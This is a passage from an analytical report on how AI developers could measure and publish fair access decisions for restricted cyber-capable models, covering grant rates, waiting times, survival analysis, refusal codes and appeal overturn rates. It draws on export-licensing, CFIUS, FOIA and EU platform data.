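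| Second half-year | 1,615 of 1,900 approved (85%) | 20 of 100 approved (20%) | 1,635 of 2,000 approved (82%) |

Between the first half-year and the second, Cedar's overall grant rate rose by almost two percentage points and the number of organisations it approved doubled. But its grant rate for competitors fell from 80% to 20%, and their share of approved organisations fell from 10% to just over 1%.

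Part of the reason is that there were more ordinary applicants. If competitors had still been 10% of applicants, the overall rate would have been 78.5% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 20%), a drop of only 1.5 points that most readers would take for normal fluctuation. A small group can lose nearly all its access with little effect on the overall rate.

A developer that reports groups separately has to define them before it knows the results. If Cedar could decide afterwards who counts as a competitor, it could raise that group's approval rate by adding a few large cloud companies that it had approved.

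### What a gap between groups proves

Competitors were less likely than ordinary applicants to get approval in Cedar's second half-year, but this doesn't prove that Cedar treated them differently from otherwise similar ordinary applicants. If Cedar refuses everyone with weak security, and 15% of ordinary applicants and 80% of competitors have weak security, applying that one rule equally would produce exactly these rates.

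That explanation is less convincing here because Cedar had approved 80% of competitors six months earlier. Either the competitors who applied became much riskier, or Cedar changed its rule or how it applied the rule. Outsiders could ask Cedar which happened and request grant rates for only the applicants that met the published security requirements. If a similar gap remained within that group, weak security would not explain it, though some other risk, such as distillation, still might.

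Another approach is an outcome test, which compares what holders do once they have access. Economists have used such tests to look for bias in lending and policing. If Cedar sets a stricter standard for competitors, one might expect the competitors it approves to misuse the model less often than other holders. But the test can be badly misleading because of a problem known as infra-marginality. A developer's standard shows up in borderline cases, whereas a misuse rate is an average over all holders, most of whom may be far from the borderline.

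Suppose a developer accepts ordinary applicants with a misuse risk of up to 5%, but accepts competitors only if their risk is 3% or less. It approves 1,000 ordinary applicants, 900 with a 1% risk and 100 with a 5% risk, so about 14 of them (1.4%) would be expected to misuse the model. It also approves 100 competitors, half with a 2% risk and half with a 3% risk, so their expected misuse rate is 2.5%. An observer who relied on these averages would conclude that the developer had been too lenient with competitors, even though it held them to a stricter standard.

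Grant rates have the same weakness. An observer wants to know what happens to a competitor that only just meets the standard, but the grant rate for competitors also includes those that would succeed or fail under any standard.

Small groups can also have low approval rates by chance. If a developer approves 85% of applicants and ten competitors apply, then without any bias, seven or fewer of them will get approval about 18% of the time, six or fewer about 5%, and five or fewer about 1%. Across ten such groups, the chance that at least one has seven or fewer approvals is roughly 86%.

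Chance is much less likely to produce a low approval rate when there are more applicants. If 100 competitors apply and 70 get approval, the rate is still 70%, but a result that low or lower would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. A programme with few applicants can pool several half-years to reach such numbers, although sudden changes will then take longer to detect. Pooling is even more useful if the developer adds noise to small counts to protect applicants' privacy.

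These calculations also assume that the decisions are independent. If seven of ten competitors want to build customer-facing products and the developer isn't accepting those, their seven failed requests result from one decision and are much weaker evidence of bias.

### Paired testing

Paired testing controls for differences in risk between applicants. Researchers submit two applications that match in every relevant respect except one, such as whether the applicant competes with the developer, and compare the decisions. Researchers have long used this method to detect discrimination in housing and employment.

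Suppose they submit 20 pairs. In 11 pairs both applications get the same answer, in eight only the ordinary applicant gets approval, and in one only the competitor does. If competing with the developer made no difference, a result at least this lopsided against competitors would occur about 2% of the time. One mismatched pair would prove very little, because some pairs would differ through error. Anthropic has written that it expects to decline some eligible applications incorrectly.

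For restricted AI models, secret tests with invented applicants are nearly unworkable. To meet Anthropic's requirements, testers would have to forge documents and make false statements about their security, which could be a crime. If a forged application succeeded, a nonexistent organisation would hold a dangerous model. Reviewers who discovered the test might become more suspicious of small, unfamiliar firms, which would hurt real applicants. A convincing fake AI company is also hard to invent, because reviewers can check whether it has released any models.

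Two real firms could apply openly and compare their results, but no two firms are similar enough for one pair to reveal much about whether a developer treats competitors differently. With the developer's consent, an auditor could more safely take applications the developer has already decided, change only the details that mark the applicant as a competitor, and give the original and altered versions to different reviewers. This avoids forging official documents or giving anyone access to a model. However, reviewers may judge more fairly if they know about the test, and they may recognise a famous applicant from the rest of its file. The test would also miss favouritism by executives or government officials who overrule the reviewers.

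### How US export licensing counts outcomes

The US government has published counts of comparable decisions for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides whether companies may export sensitive goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its most recent detailed breakdown appears to be for fiscal year 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The bureau processed 37,943 licence applications:

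| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 32,365 | 85% |
| Returned without action | 4,998 | 13% |
| Denied | 580 | 2% |

When the bureau returns an application without action, it has neither granted nor formally refused it, and the exporter still has no licence. The bureau approved 98% of the applications that it either approved or denied, but 85% of all those it processed, including the ones it returned.

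The State Department, which licenses military exports, is a more extreme case. Over three years it approved about 82% of nearly 3,000 applications for exports to South Korea and denied just three, an official told Export Compliance Daily (2025). It returned almost all the rest because they were incomplete or it needed more information. Roughly 500 applications therefore ended without a licence, but a count of denials would include only three of them. Many of those exporters may have reapplied successfully, but the figures do not show how many. An AI developer that returns incomplete applications should therefore report how many applicants later succeed, not least because it could relabel refusals as incomplete applications.

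The bureau's main breakdown, which covers all goods, also has no category for revocations. For firearms and related items in 2023, the bureau lists 5,211 approvals, 391 returns, 72 denials and 433 revocations, so revocations were six times as common as denials. The firearms passage misprints the share returned as 46.4%, but the counts give 6.4%. Readers can correct the error only because the bureau printed the counts next to the percentages, which is a good reason for AI developers to do the same.

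The bureau has also released figures for Chinese companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American goods. From 2018 to 2023 it approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving them, or 67% (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The bureau lists companies because it considers them a risk, so the lower approval rate is not a sign of unfairness.

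The number of applications in this group rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) attributes the growth to rule changes that required licences for many more transactions. For instance, American companies needed a licence if they knew that their test equipment would help to make products for the Chinese technology company Huawei, even if they sent nothing to Huawei. The approval rates for 2018 and 2021 therefore cover very different sets of requests. An AI developer's approval rates will also cover different sets of requests before and after it moves a capability from its public model to a restricted tier, or back again.

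The approval rate is different when measured by value. In 2021 the bureau decided applications worth nearly $560 billion from this group and approved $222 billion, about 40%. Access to AI models has no comparable dollar value, but a developer could count permitted users as well as organisations, since one testing firm's approval may cover 75 people and another's only one.

More recent figures are less detailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports about 30,500 applications processed in 2025, but its main text does not break them down into approvals, returns and denials. PolicyRisk's summary of the law requiring the report, *§4824 Annual Report to Congress*, lists processing times among the required subjects but does not list this breakdown.

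The bureau contrasts the more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List with 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, and describes the earlier practice as rubber-stamping. That is a drop from about 44 licences a month to about two. But the bureau doesn't say how many exporters applied in either period, so the drop may reflect more denials, fewer applications or longer waits. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that the bureau is holding some routine applications indefinitely, and a count of processed applications would leave those out. The earlier data did include applications, and about a third of the requests involving Chinese companies on the list had failed, which fits poorly with the description of rubber-stamping.

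A 2025 law should give Congress a better denominator for calculating approval and refusal rates. It requires the bureau to report each application involving listed companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and whether it approved the application. The law exempts these reports from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

### What withdrawals hide: the CFIUS figures

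The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, with or without conditions, or refer it to the president, who can prohibit it. The companies can also withdraw their notice, the formal filing that describes the deal, if the committee agrees.

CFIUS received 207 notices in 2025. The table sorts them by outcome and then gives an estimate of the number of separate deals, since a deal that companies withdrew and refiled within the year counts as two notices. The number cleared is the total minus all the other outcomes, assuming that those outcomes do not overlap.

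| Outcome of 2025 notices | Notices | Separate deals |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 141 | 141 |
| Withdrawn, refiled in 2025 | 37 | Counted in other rows |
| Withdrawn, refiled in 2026 | 14 | 14 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned over security concerns or terms | 7 | 7 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 | 3 |
| Rejected, for example as incomplete | 3 | 3 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 | 2 |
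| Total | 207 | 170 |

CFIUS cleared about 68% of notices but 83% of deals. It granted fifteen of the clearances only after the companies accepted security measures, such as limits on who could use certain technology. These conditional clearances are the closest equivalent to a partial grant of access to an AI model.

National security concerns stopped at least nine deals in 2025, but a count of prohibitions would include only two. In seven more cases, the companies gave up after the committee either found no measures that would resolve its concerns or proposed measures that they would not accept. The ten-year totals show the same imbalance, with 2,263 notices, 555 withdrawals and only nine presidential decisions.

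Companies refiled 51 of the 61 notices they withdrew in 2025, so most withdrawals were not disguised refusals. According to CFIUS, most of these companies had learned that their deal posed a security risk and wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. The share of notices that companies withdrew and refiled grew from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025 (Clifford Chance, 2026). The committee might be finding more risks, or negotiations might be taking longer, but the counts alone can't show which.

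Refiling also distorts comparisons between countries. Investors from China filed the most notices in 2025, with 33. But when CFIUS counted each deal only once, the leading countries were Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Someone looking for unequal treatment could easily mistake repeated filings by the same Chinese investors for filings on new deals.

An AI developer could hide refusals in the same way without falsifying anything. If a reviewer tells an applicant that approval is unlikely, and the applicant withdraws to avoid a refusal on its record, the developer reports one refusal fewer. CFIUS limits this problem by reporting how far each review had progressed when the company withdrew, how many companies refiled, and why the others gave up. AI developers could publish the same breakdown for each tier, along with the number of applicants who withdrew on a reviewer's advice.

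## Waiting times and undecided requests

An organisation that applies for a restricted tier and never gets an answer does not appear in any count of refusals. Delay can therefore work as a refusal without the developer having to give a reason that outsiders could compare with its criteria, or a decision that the applicant could challenge.

From 2010 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sent some applications for tax-exempt status to a special team, partly because the applicants had names such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots". For 13 months the IRS did no work on most of them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2013) reviewed 296 of these applications. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 and denied none, and applicants had withdrawn 28. The other 160 had been open for 206 to 1,138 days. A report that listed only approvals and denials would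 have shown 108 approvals and no denials, and would have left out the 160 open applications.

TIGTA blamed poor management, and officials told it that nobody outside the IRS had influenced the criteria. A follow-up audit, TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), quotes an IRS analysis of 199 of the groups. From their names, about three quarters appeared conservative and fewer than ten appeared left-leaning. Some left-leaning groups also had long delays. The case looks more like mismanagement than a deliberate plan.

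Delay also helps applicants with connections. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that several American exporters hired law firms with personal ties to licensing officials just to learn where their applications stood. Smaller exporters are less able to do this.

### Why a late approval is worth less

Anthropic has been releasing a new restricted Mythos model about every ten weeks, so an applicant that waits ten weeks may get access just as the next model arrives. The approval will usually cover the new model too, but the applicant will have missed the whole period in which the old one was the best available. OpenAI also replaces its models quickly. It already offers two successors to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it will remove from its developer platform on 1 February 2027.

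Security teams waiting for a decision lose part of their head start on attackers, as well as the use of a new product. In August, Anthropic described early access through Project Glasswing as "a window of time", which closes once attackers have similar models. If that window lasts 180 days, a hospital that waits 60 days for a decision loses a third of it.

### Four waits that an average can mix

A single figure for waiting time can combine the time to a first reply, the time to a decision, the time to working access, and the gap between when one group gets access and when the next group does.

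Anthropic's published targets for its Cyber Verification Program cover only the first reply to each applicant, an email with "a decision or a request for more information". Anthropic could meet a two-day target by asking a question on the second day and deciding a month later.

In early October, Anthropic had one target of seven business days for all applications. By early December, it aimed to reply within two days for Defense Access, about one week for applications to use the programme in products or services for customers, and two weeks for Red Team Access, though it warned that high demand was making Red Team reviews take longer. It makes sense to handle simple applications faster, but Specialized Access, the tier with the slowest reviews, no longer had a target.

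OpenAI does not say on its Daybreak pages how long a decision takes. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, verifies its business through an outside company called Persona, and waits while OpenAI checks its eligibility. After approval, OpenAI sets up the access and an administrator switches it on. The only stated waiting time is the 10 to 15 minutes before a changed setting takes effect.

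Working access can come well after a decision. An applicant that uses a cloud provider might get approval for Defense Access in two days and then wait another week for Mythos. OpenAI told some individual Daybreak Blue users to reapply, without guaranteeing approval, after it removed their access because of a fault in its own verification process. If OpenAI timed only the new applications, its figures would leave out the days these users had already lost.

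An applicant's recorded wait does not show how much earlier other groups got access. Anthropic announced access for the first Glasswing partners on 7 April. Customers of its Claude Security product could run scans with Mythos 5 from 21 August, 136 days later, and applications for direct access to Mythos 5.1 opened on 6 October, 182 days after the first announcement. A firm that applied that day and was approved two days later would have a recorded wait of two days, although the first partners had been using Mythos models for about half a year. To show this gap, a developer would have to publish the date on which each group first got access to a given level of ability.

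A developer can also shorten its reported waits by choosing when the clock starts and stops. US export rules require a decision, or referral to the president, within 90 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* start the clock when the bureau registers an application, which may be later than when the exporter submits it. The clock stops while the bureau waits for an exporter to answer a question. This is fair if the exporter is slow, but an official can stop the clock with a needless question. The IRS asked many of the delayed groups for unnecessary information, such as lists of their donors.

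An AI developer could publish both the total wait and the part of it that the developer controlled. It should also keep counting the wait if it grants a lower tier while considering the higher one, and count from the first application if a refused organisation reapplies. An applicant that is refused on day 10, reapplies on day 17 and is approved on day 30 has waited 30 days, but a developer that timed only the second application would report 13.

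### Why decided cases mislead

Suppose a developer has received 100 requests. It has decided 40 of them, with a median wait of 10 days, and the other 60 have been open for at least 120 days. A report that covered only decided requests would give a median wait of 10 days. But the median for all 100 requests will be at least 120 days, however soon the developer decides the rest, because more than half have already been open that long.

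Of the IRS's 296 applications, 54% had been open for at least 206 days, so the median wait was at least that long. The IRS's goal for that year was 121 days.

Reporting waiting times only for decided requests also rewards developers for leaving old requests undecided. If the developer decided its 60 old requests a month later, its reported median would jump from 10 days to at least 150. It could have kept the lower figure by leaving those applicants waiting.

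### Counting open cases with survival analysis

If a request has been open for 30 days, we know that its total wait will exceed 30 days, but not by how much. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for data in which some waits may not have ended. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Its most common tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, counts each open case for as long as it has been open.

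Suppose a developer received ten requests on different dates. It decided five of them, after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 days. The other five are still open, one after 15 days, two after 30 and two after 70. For each waiting time at which a decision came, we take the requests known to have waited that long and calculate the fraction that remained undecided. We then multiply these fractions.

| Days since request | Requests known to have waited this long | Decided on this day | Estimated share still undecided |
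|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 69% × 3/4 = 51% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 51% × 2/3 = 34% |

Only seven requests count on day 20. Two already had decisions, and one has been open for just 15 days, so nobody knows whether it will still be open on day 20.

The estimated median wait is 60 days, because the estimated share of requests still undecided first falls below half on day 60. The median of the five decided requests is 20 days, and treating all the open requests as if they ended today gives 30 days, but both figures are too low.

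The estimate can't show how long it takes for 90% of applicants to get a decision, because about a third are still waiting when the data ends. The developer should report that figure as "more than 70 days". It should also publish the number of requests used to calculate each step, since the last step here is based on only three.

The method assumes that an open request will take about as long as other requests that were still open after the same wait. This is reasonable if requests are open only because they arrived recently, but less so for withdrawn requests, because applicants who give up may have been facing the longest waits.

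To estimate the wait for approval rather than for any decision, the developer should report the share of all applicants, including those refused, who have been approved by each day. Suppose it refuses 50 of 100 applicants on day 5 and approves the other 50 on day 10. The share approved by day 10 is 50%, but the Kaplan-Meier method would give an estimate of 100% if the developer treated the refusals as open cases.

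### Figures worth publishing

For each tier and type of applicant, a developer should publish the median and 90th-percentile waits, with open cases included, and the age of its open cases. For example, it might report that firms made 200 requests for Red Team Access between January and March, that half were decided within 12 days and 90% within 70, and that 14 were still open on 30 June, the oldest after 171 days.

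Waiting times need to be broken down by type of applicant as much as grant rates do. If competitors make up 5% of applicants, a developer could leave every one of them waiting indefinitely and still decide 90% of all requests within a few weeks.

The House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on export licences, has much of what an AI developer would need for reporting waiting times. It would require the Commerce Department to report quarterly figures for average and median processing times, measured from the exporter's first submission to the day it learns the decision. The department would also report how many applications were at each stage, including those "on hold without action", and how many had been pending for 90 days or more, with a summary of the reasons. But the bill doesn't require a 90th percentile or publication of the reports, which would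 go to congressional committees.

US agencies already publish figures on open cases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records. Each agency must list its ten oldest pending requests, with the date it received each one. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) also counts backlogged requests, those open for longer than the legal limit, which is 20 working days or up to 30 in unusual circumstances.

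In fiscal year 2025, agencies processed a record 1,635,055 requests but received 1,707,197, and their backlog grew by 27% to 339,671. NOTUS, a news site, reported that the State Department's backlog alone rose from more than 21,000 requests to more than 27,000. Without the backlog figures, the record number of processed requests would look like a complete success.

The averages are harder to interpret. Simple requests took an average of 49 days, up from 44 the year before. Agencies decided 91% of applications for faster handling within ten days, yet the average for those decisions was 25 days. A few very slow decisions could explain this, or the Department of Justice may have given small, slow agencies the same weight as large, fast ones when it calculated the average. An AI developer that published percentiles for each tier would avoid both problems.

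### Innocent reasons for delay

Long waits often have causes other than favouritism. FOIA requests rose by 14% in 2025, while the number of full-time staff handling them fell by 14%. Many of those who left were experienced, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). An AI developer can easily face a similar surge in requests when it releases a new model.

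Comparing groups that applied in the same weeks removes much of the effect of a surge in requests. Suppose a developer takes 10 days to decide any request submitted in a quiet week and 40 days to decide any submitted in a busy one. If 90% of ordinary applicants apply in quiet weeks and 90% of competitors apply in busy weeks, ordinary applicants will wait 13 days on average and competitors 37. The developer has treated both groups identically, so a comparison within each week would show no gap.

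Some requests are also harder to decide than others. In the CSIS survey's comparison of only 27 firms, exporters that named China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, against 135 days for the others. Exports to China may raise harder security questions. Comparing waiting times among applicants who want the same tier for similar work would reduce the effect of such differences in difficulty.

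A developer can treat everyone in a queue equally and still choose unfairly who goes into it. All the applications that the IRS sent to its special team had substantial delays, so comparing waiting times within that queue would not have revealed that the IRS had selected them based on their names. Outsiders therefore need to know who gets extra review as well as how long it takes.

Where requests stall can also help explain a delay. If they wait at the start for review, the developer probably has too few reviewers, but understaffing is a weaker explanation if they wait at the end for senior approval. Exporters told CSIS about both kinds of delay, and several said that licences for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage until the bureau's leaders settled their policy.

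### The slowdown in export licensing

The official average processing time for US export licences rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the 2025 processing as expeditious, because the average was well below the 90-day limit despite a 43-day government shutdown. By these figures, almost all of the increase came in 2024, before the current administration took office, although critics often compare 2025 with 2023.

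However, the official average covers only the applications that the bureau processed, so an application left unprocessed all year does not raise it. The bureau processed roughly 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. Exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, conducted from January to March 2026, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit.

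A July survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group, had similar results. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66% of companies had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration.

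Each survey had only 31 respondents, and some companies may have answered both. CSIS recruited respondents through trade associations, and about two thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry. Firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. The answers therefore can't give a reliable average for all exporters, but they are good evidence that some applications had been open for far longer than 62 days.

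Chip exports to allies are delayed as well as those to China. Licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. This figure is not directly comparable with the official average, because chips may need more review than most goods. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the bureau how many applications it had received and how many it had processed. With those two numbers, outsiders could tell whether the queue was growing, but they would also need the age of the open applications to know how long exporters had been waiting.

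## Reasons, appeals and reversals

An applicant that is refused access often knows things about its own case that the reviewer missed. If applicants can appeal, the overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that reverse the original decision, can tell outsiders something about the quality of those decisions. But the rate is only informative if applicants know about the decision, get a reason specific enough to answer, and can expect a different reviewer with the power to change the result. Otherwise, the rate may be low only because appeals have little chance of succeeding.

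Anthropic sent a Claude user in Georgia a ban letter that was too vague to rebut. It cited "a large number of signals" that violated the company's Usage Policy, but no particular rule or action, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). The user was one of several who lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, including a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is available. The users suspected they were banned for their nationality, although Anthropic's published policy restricts access only by location. Anthropic had not commented. If Anthropic had given location as the reason, the man in New Zealand could have sent his visa to show where he lived. If it had given nationality, an appeal would have been pointless, but outsiders would have learned of an unpublished rule.

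The letter also said that Anthropic's team had reviewed the signals. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs appeals to the Safeguards team and does not promise a different reviewer. EU law at least forbids online platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, as a parliamentary question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes.

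Some reversals happen outside the appeal process. In April, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm, and offered only an online form as recourse. Belo regained access 15 hours later, after a public outcry, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) leaves open whether the outcry was the cause. The OECD's incident entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), treats the restored access as confirmation that the suspension was a mistake. It probably was, but a developer might also restore access just to end bad publicity. A useful record would state what prompted each reversal and whether restoring many accounts at one company counts as one reversal or many.

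### Coded reasons

Developers could make refusals easier to answer and compare by choosing the reason for each one from a short public list. The table lists five proposed codes.

| Code | What the applicant could send in reply | What should make the code rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity not verified | A better document or a correction | Fewer faults in the checks |
| Security requirements unmet | Proof that it has added the missing control | Applicants securing their systems |
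| Misuse risk | Evidence about its work and customers | Stronger safeguards on the model |
| Location | Proof of where it operates | A change in law or policy |
| Capacity | Nothing useful | More computing power or reviewers |

The location code needs separate entries for residence, nationality and government orders, because each calls for a different reply. An applicant may also fail several checks, and the developer should record every failure. Otherwise the figures depend on the order of the checks, since an applicant that fails the identity check never reaches the security check.

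Suppose a developer called Dogwood decides 1,000 applications in each half-year and refuses 200 each time, for these main reasons:

| Code | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity not verified | 60 | 55 |
| Security requirements unmet | 80 | 30 |
| Misuse risk | 20 | 85 |
| Location | 10 | 10 |
| Capacity | 30 | 20 |

The refusal rate stays at 20%, but Dogwood's most common reason is now misuse risk, which depends on its own judgement. Before, it mostly cited problems an applicant could fix. Perhaps applicants improved their security and a riskier group happened to apply. To check, outsiders could ask what happened to the 80 organisations that Dogwood refused over security in the first half-year. If 50 of them added the missing controls and reapplied, and Dogwood then refused 40 of those for misuse risk, that would be a strong warning sign of drift, unless Dogwood could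 show that it had recorded the misuse risk the first time.

A shortage of computing power should affect all applicants for the same tier in the same weeks about equally. If Dogwood uses the capacity code mostly when it refuses competitors, capacity is probably not the real reason.

### Retries in place of appeals

Neither of the two large cyber programmes describes a way to appeal a refusal. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply, and recommends this mainly to those whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence. A refusal may have been correct even if a later application succeeds because of new evidence, so successful reapplications can't be used to measure an overturn rate. An approval based on the same evidence would be closer to a reversal.

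Around August, OpenAI said on a help page that verification for its Daybreak programme "does not support retries or appeals" and that support staff could not provide "additional details" about a result. OpenAI has since removed that sentence. Applicants may now try again if the verification screen offers another attempt, but support staff still cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, so applicants cannot appeal to a second reviewer.

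People who lose individual access because of their plan or account security get a more useful notice. It shows which requirement they no longer meet, so they can fix the problem and reapply.

Several users have complained on OpenAI's community forum about failed verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher writes that he passed the identity check but still could not get access, although Anthropic had immediately approved him for its own programme. A colleague succeeded after trying several devices. In Alenezi's *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a bug hunter reports that the check kept looping, and another user replies that registration worked on an iPhone after trouble on Windows and Android. These two cases look more like technical faults than judgements about risk.

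*Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026) describes a user who lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed. After subscribing again, the user got neither an approval nor a clear refusal. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a user's account of losing access in August through OpenAI's error, after using the programme for more than a month. Support told the user to reapply, and the user failed the new eligibility check.

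These individual complaints do not show how often verification fails, because people whose verification worked have little reason to post, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them there are. Two of the complaints quote a message that the user's identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible", which leaves the reason for the refusal unclear. With separate codes for those two reasons and a third for technical faults, the users would have known whether to try another device, submit different documents or make other plans.

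### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes appeal figures for bans from Claude. They cover everyone from paying companies to fake accounts, but not refusals of access to a restricted tier. They are still useful here because overturn rates for a restricted tier, if a developer published them, would raise the same problems of interpretation.

The series starts with the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

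| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Reversals per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 37 |

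Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic (2026) does not explain the change or break the bans down by reason.

*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, took the latest figures as proof that appeals are almost useless, because about nine in ten fail. It assumed that most people who appeal are genuine heavy users. If most of them had broken the rules, a 10% success rate could be right or even too high. The article also left out the earlier half-years, when appeals succeeded about a third as often.

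The rate may be higher because Anthropic made more mistakes. It bans about 63,000 accounts a day, which would take one person over 1,000 hours to check at one minute each, so automated systems must handle most bans. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) confirms that classifiers power its detection and enforcement.

But the overturn rate could also have risen because reviewers got better at finding mistakes. Suppose that in late 2025, 120 of every 1,000 appeals came from people who had done nothing wrong, and reviewers accepted 33 of them. If reviewers in 2026 accepted 106 of the same 120, the overturn rate would be 10.6% with no more mistaken bans than before. If reviewers were no better at finding mistakes, about 385 of every 1,000 appeals would have to come from innocent people to produce that rate. Even then, Anthropic might not have banned more innocent people,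 since their share of appeals would also rise if guilty users appealed less often.

The mix of bans may have changed too. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave only Usage Policy violations as grounds for a ban. In the next report, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The overturn rate hardly moved in that half-year, so the longer list alone doesn't explain the later jump. However, Anthropic had begun asking some users for ID by April 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists use by people under 18 among the reasons for a ban. An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a child can prove their age with a passport. For example, if reviewers reversed 3% of ordinary bans on appeal and 30% of bans that a document can disprove, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6% if bans of the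 second kind grew from 1% to 28% of appeals.

Mass bans of fake accounts probably explain some of the growth in bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. But if 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were of fake accounts whose operators never appealed, all 398,000 appeals must have come from the other 1.4 million. That is an appeal rate of 28%, about eight times the rate in the previous half-year. The operators may also have appealed, since appeals are easy to automate, but then the overturn rate would probably be lower. A faulty automated rule that banned many genuine users at once fits the figures better. At the previous half-year's reversal rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans, so a few such faults could account for the other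 29,000 reversals.

Timing matters less. Some of the reversals may come from appeals filed in 2025, but Anthropic would have had to reverse more than half of the previous half-year's appeals to account for all of the extra 29,000. Appeals still open at the end of June make the reversal rate look lower than it was. If 100,000 were open, the rate among decided appeals was about 14%.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Anthropic could separate them with data it already has or could collect:

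| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| More mistakes | Random samples of all bans, appealed or not, contain more errors than samples from 2025 |
| Fairer or more lenient review | Today's reviewers reverse more of a set of old appeals than the original reviewers did |
| Different appellants | Overturn rates stay level for each ban reason and type of account, while the mix changes |
| Faulty mass bans | Reversals cluster around a few dates or detection rules |
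| Timing | The jump disappears when reversals go with the period of the appeal |

The random sample matters most, because no one appealed 96.5% of bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake and there were no other mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly banned 1.2 million. A careful check of 1,000 random bans would greatly narrow this range. If ten of them were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, or roughly 55,000 to 210,000 accounts.

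### Overturn rates in the EU

Social media users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These bodies publish much higher overturn rates than Anthropic does.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms' own reviewers reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the law's first two years. Creatives Unite's *DSA* gives a reversal rate of 52% for cases that the independent bodies closed in the first half of 2025. Two of these bodies have since published more detail, Appeals Centre Europe in its *Transparency Report* (2026) and User Rights in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026). Employees of User Rights and of a company that sells moderation software wrote the second of these, so they have an interest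 in the system's success.

| Decisions | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Appeals Centre, cases where it saw the content (2,907) | 59% |
| Appeals Centre, all decisions (10,285) | 88% |
| Appeals Centre, account suspensions where it saw the content (fewer than 150) | 35% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 84.4% |

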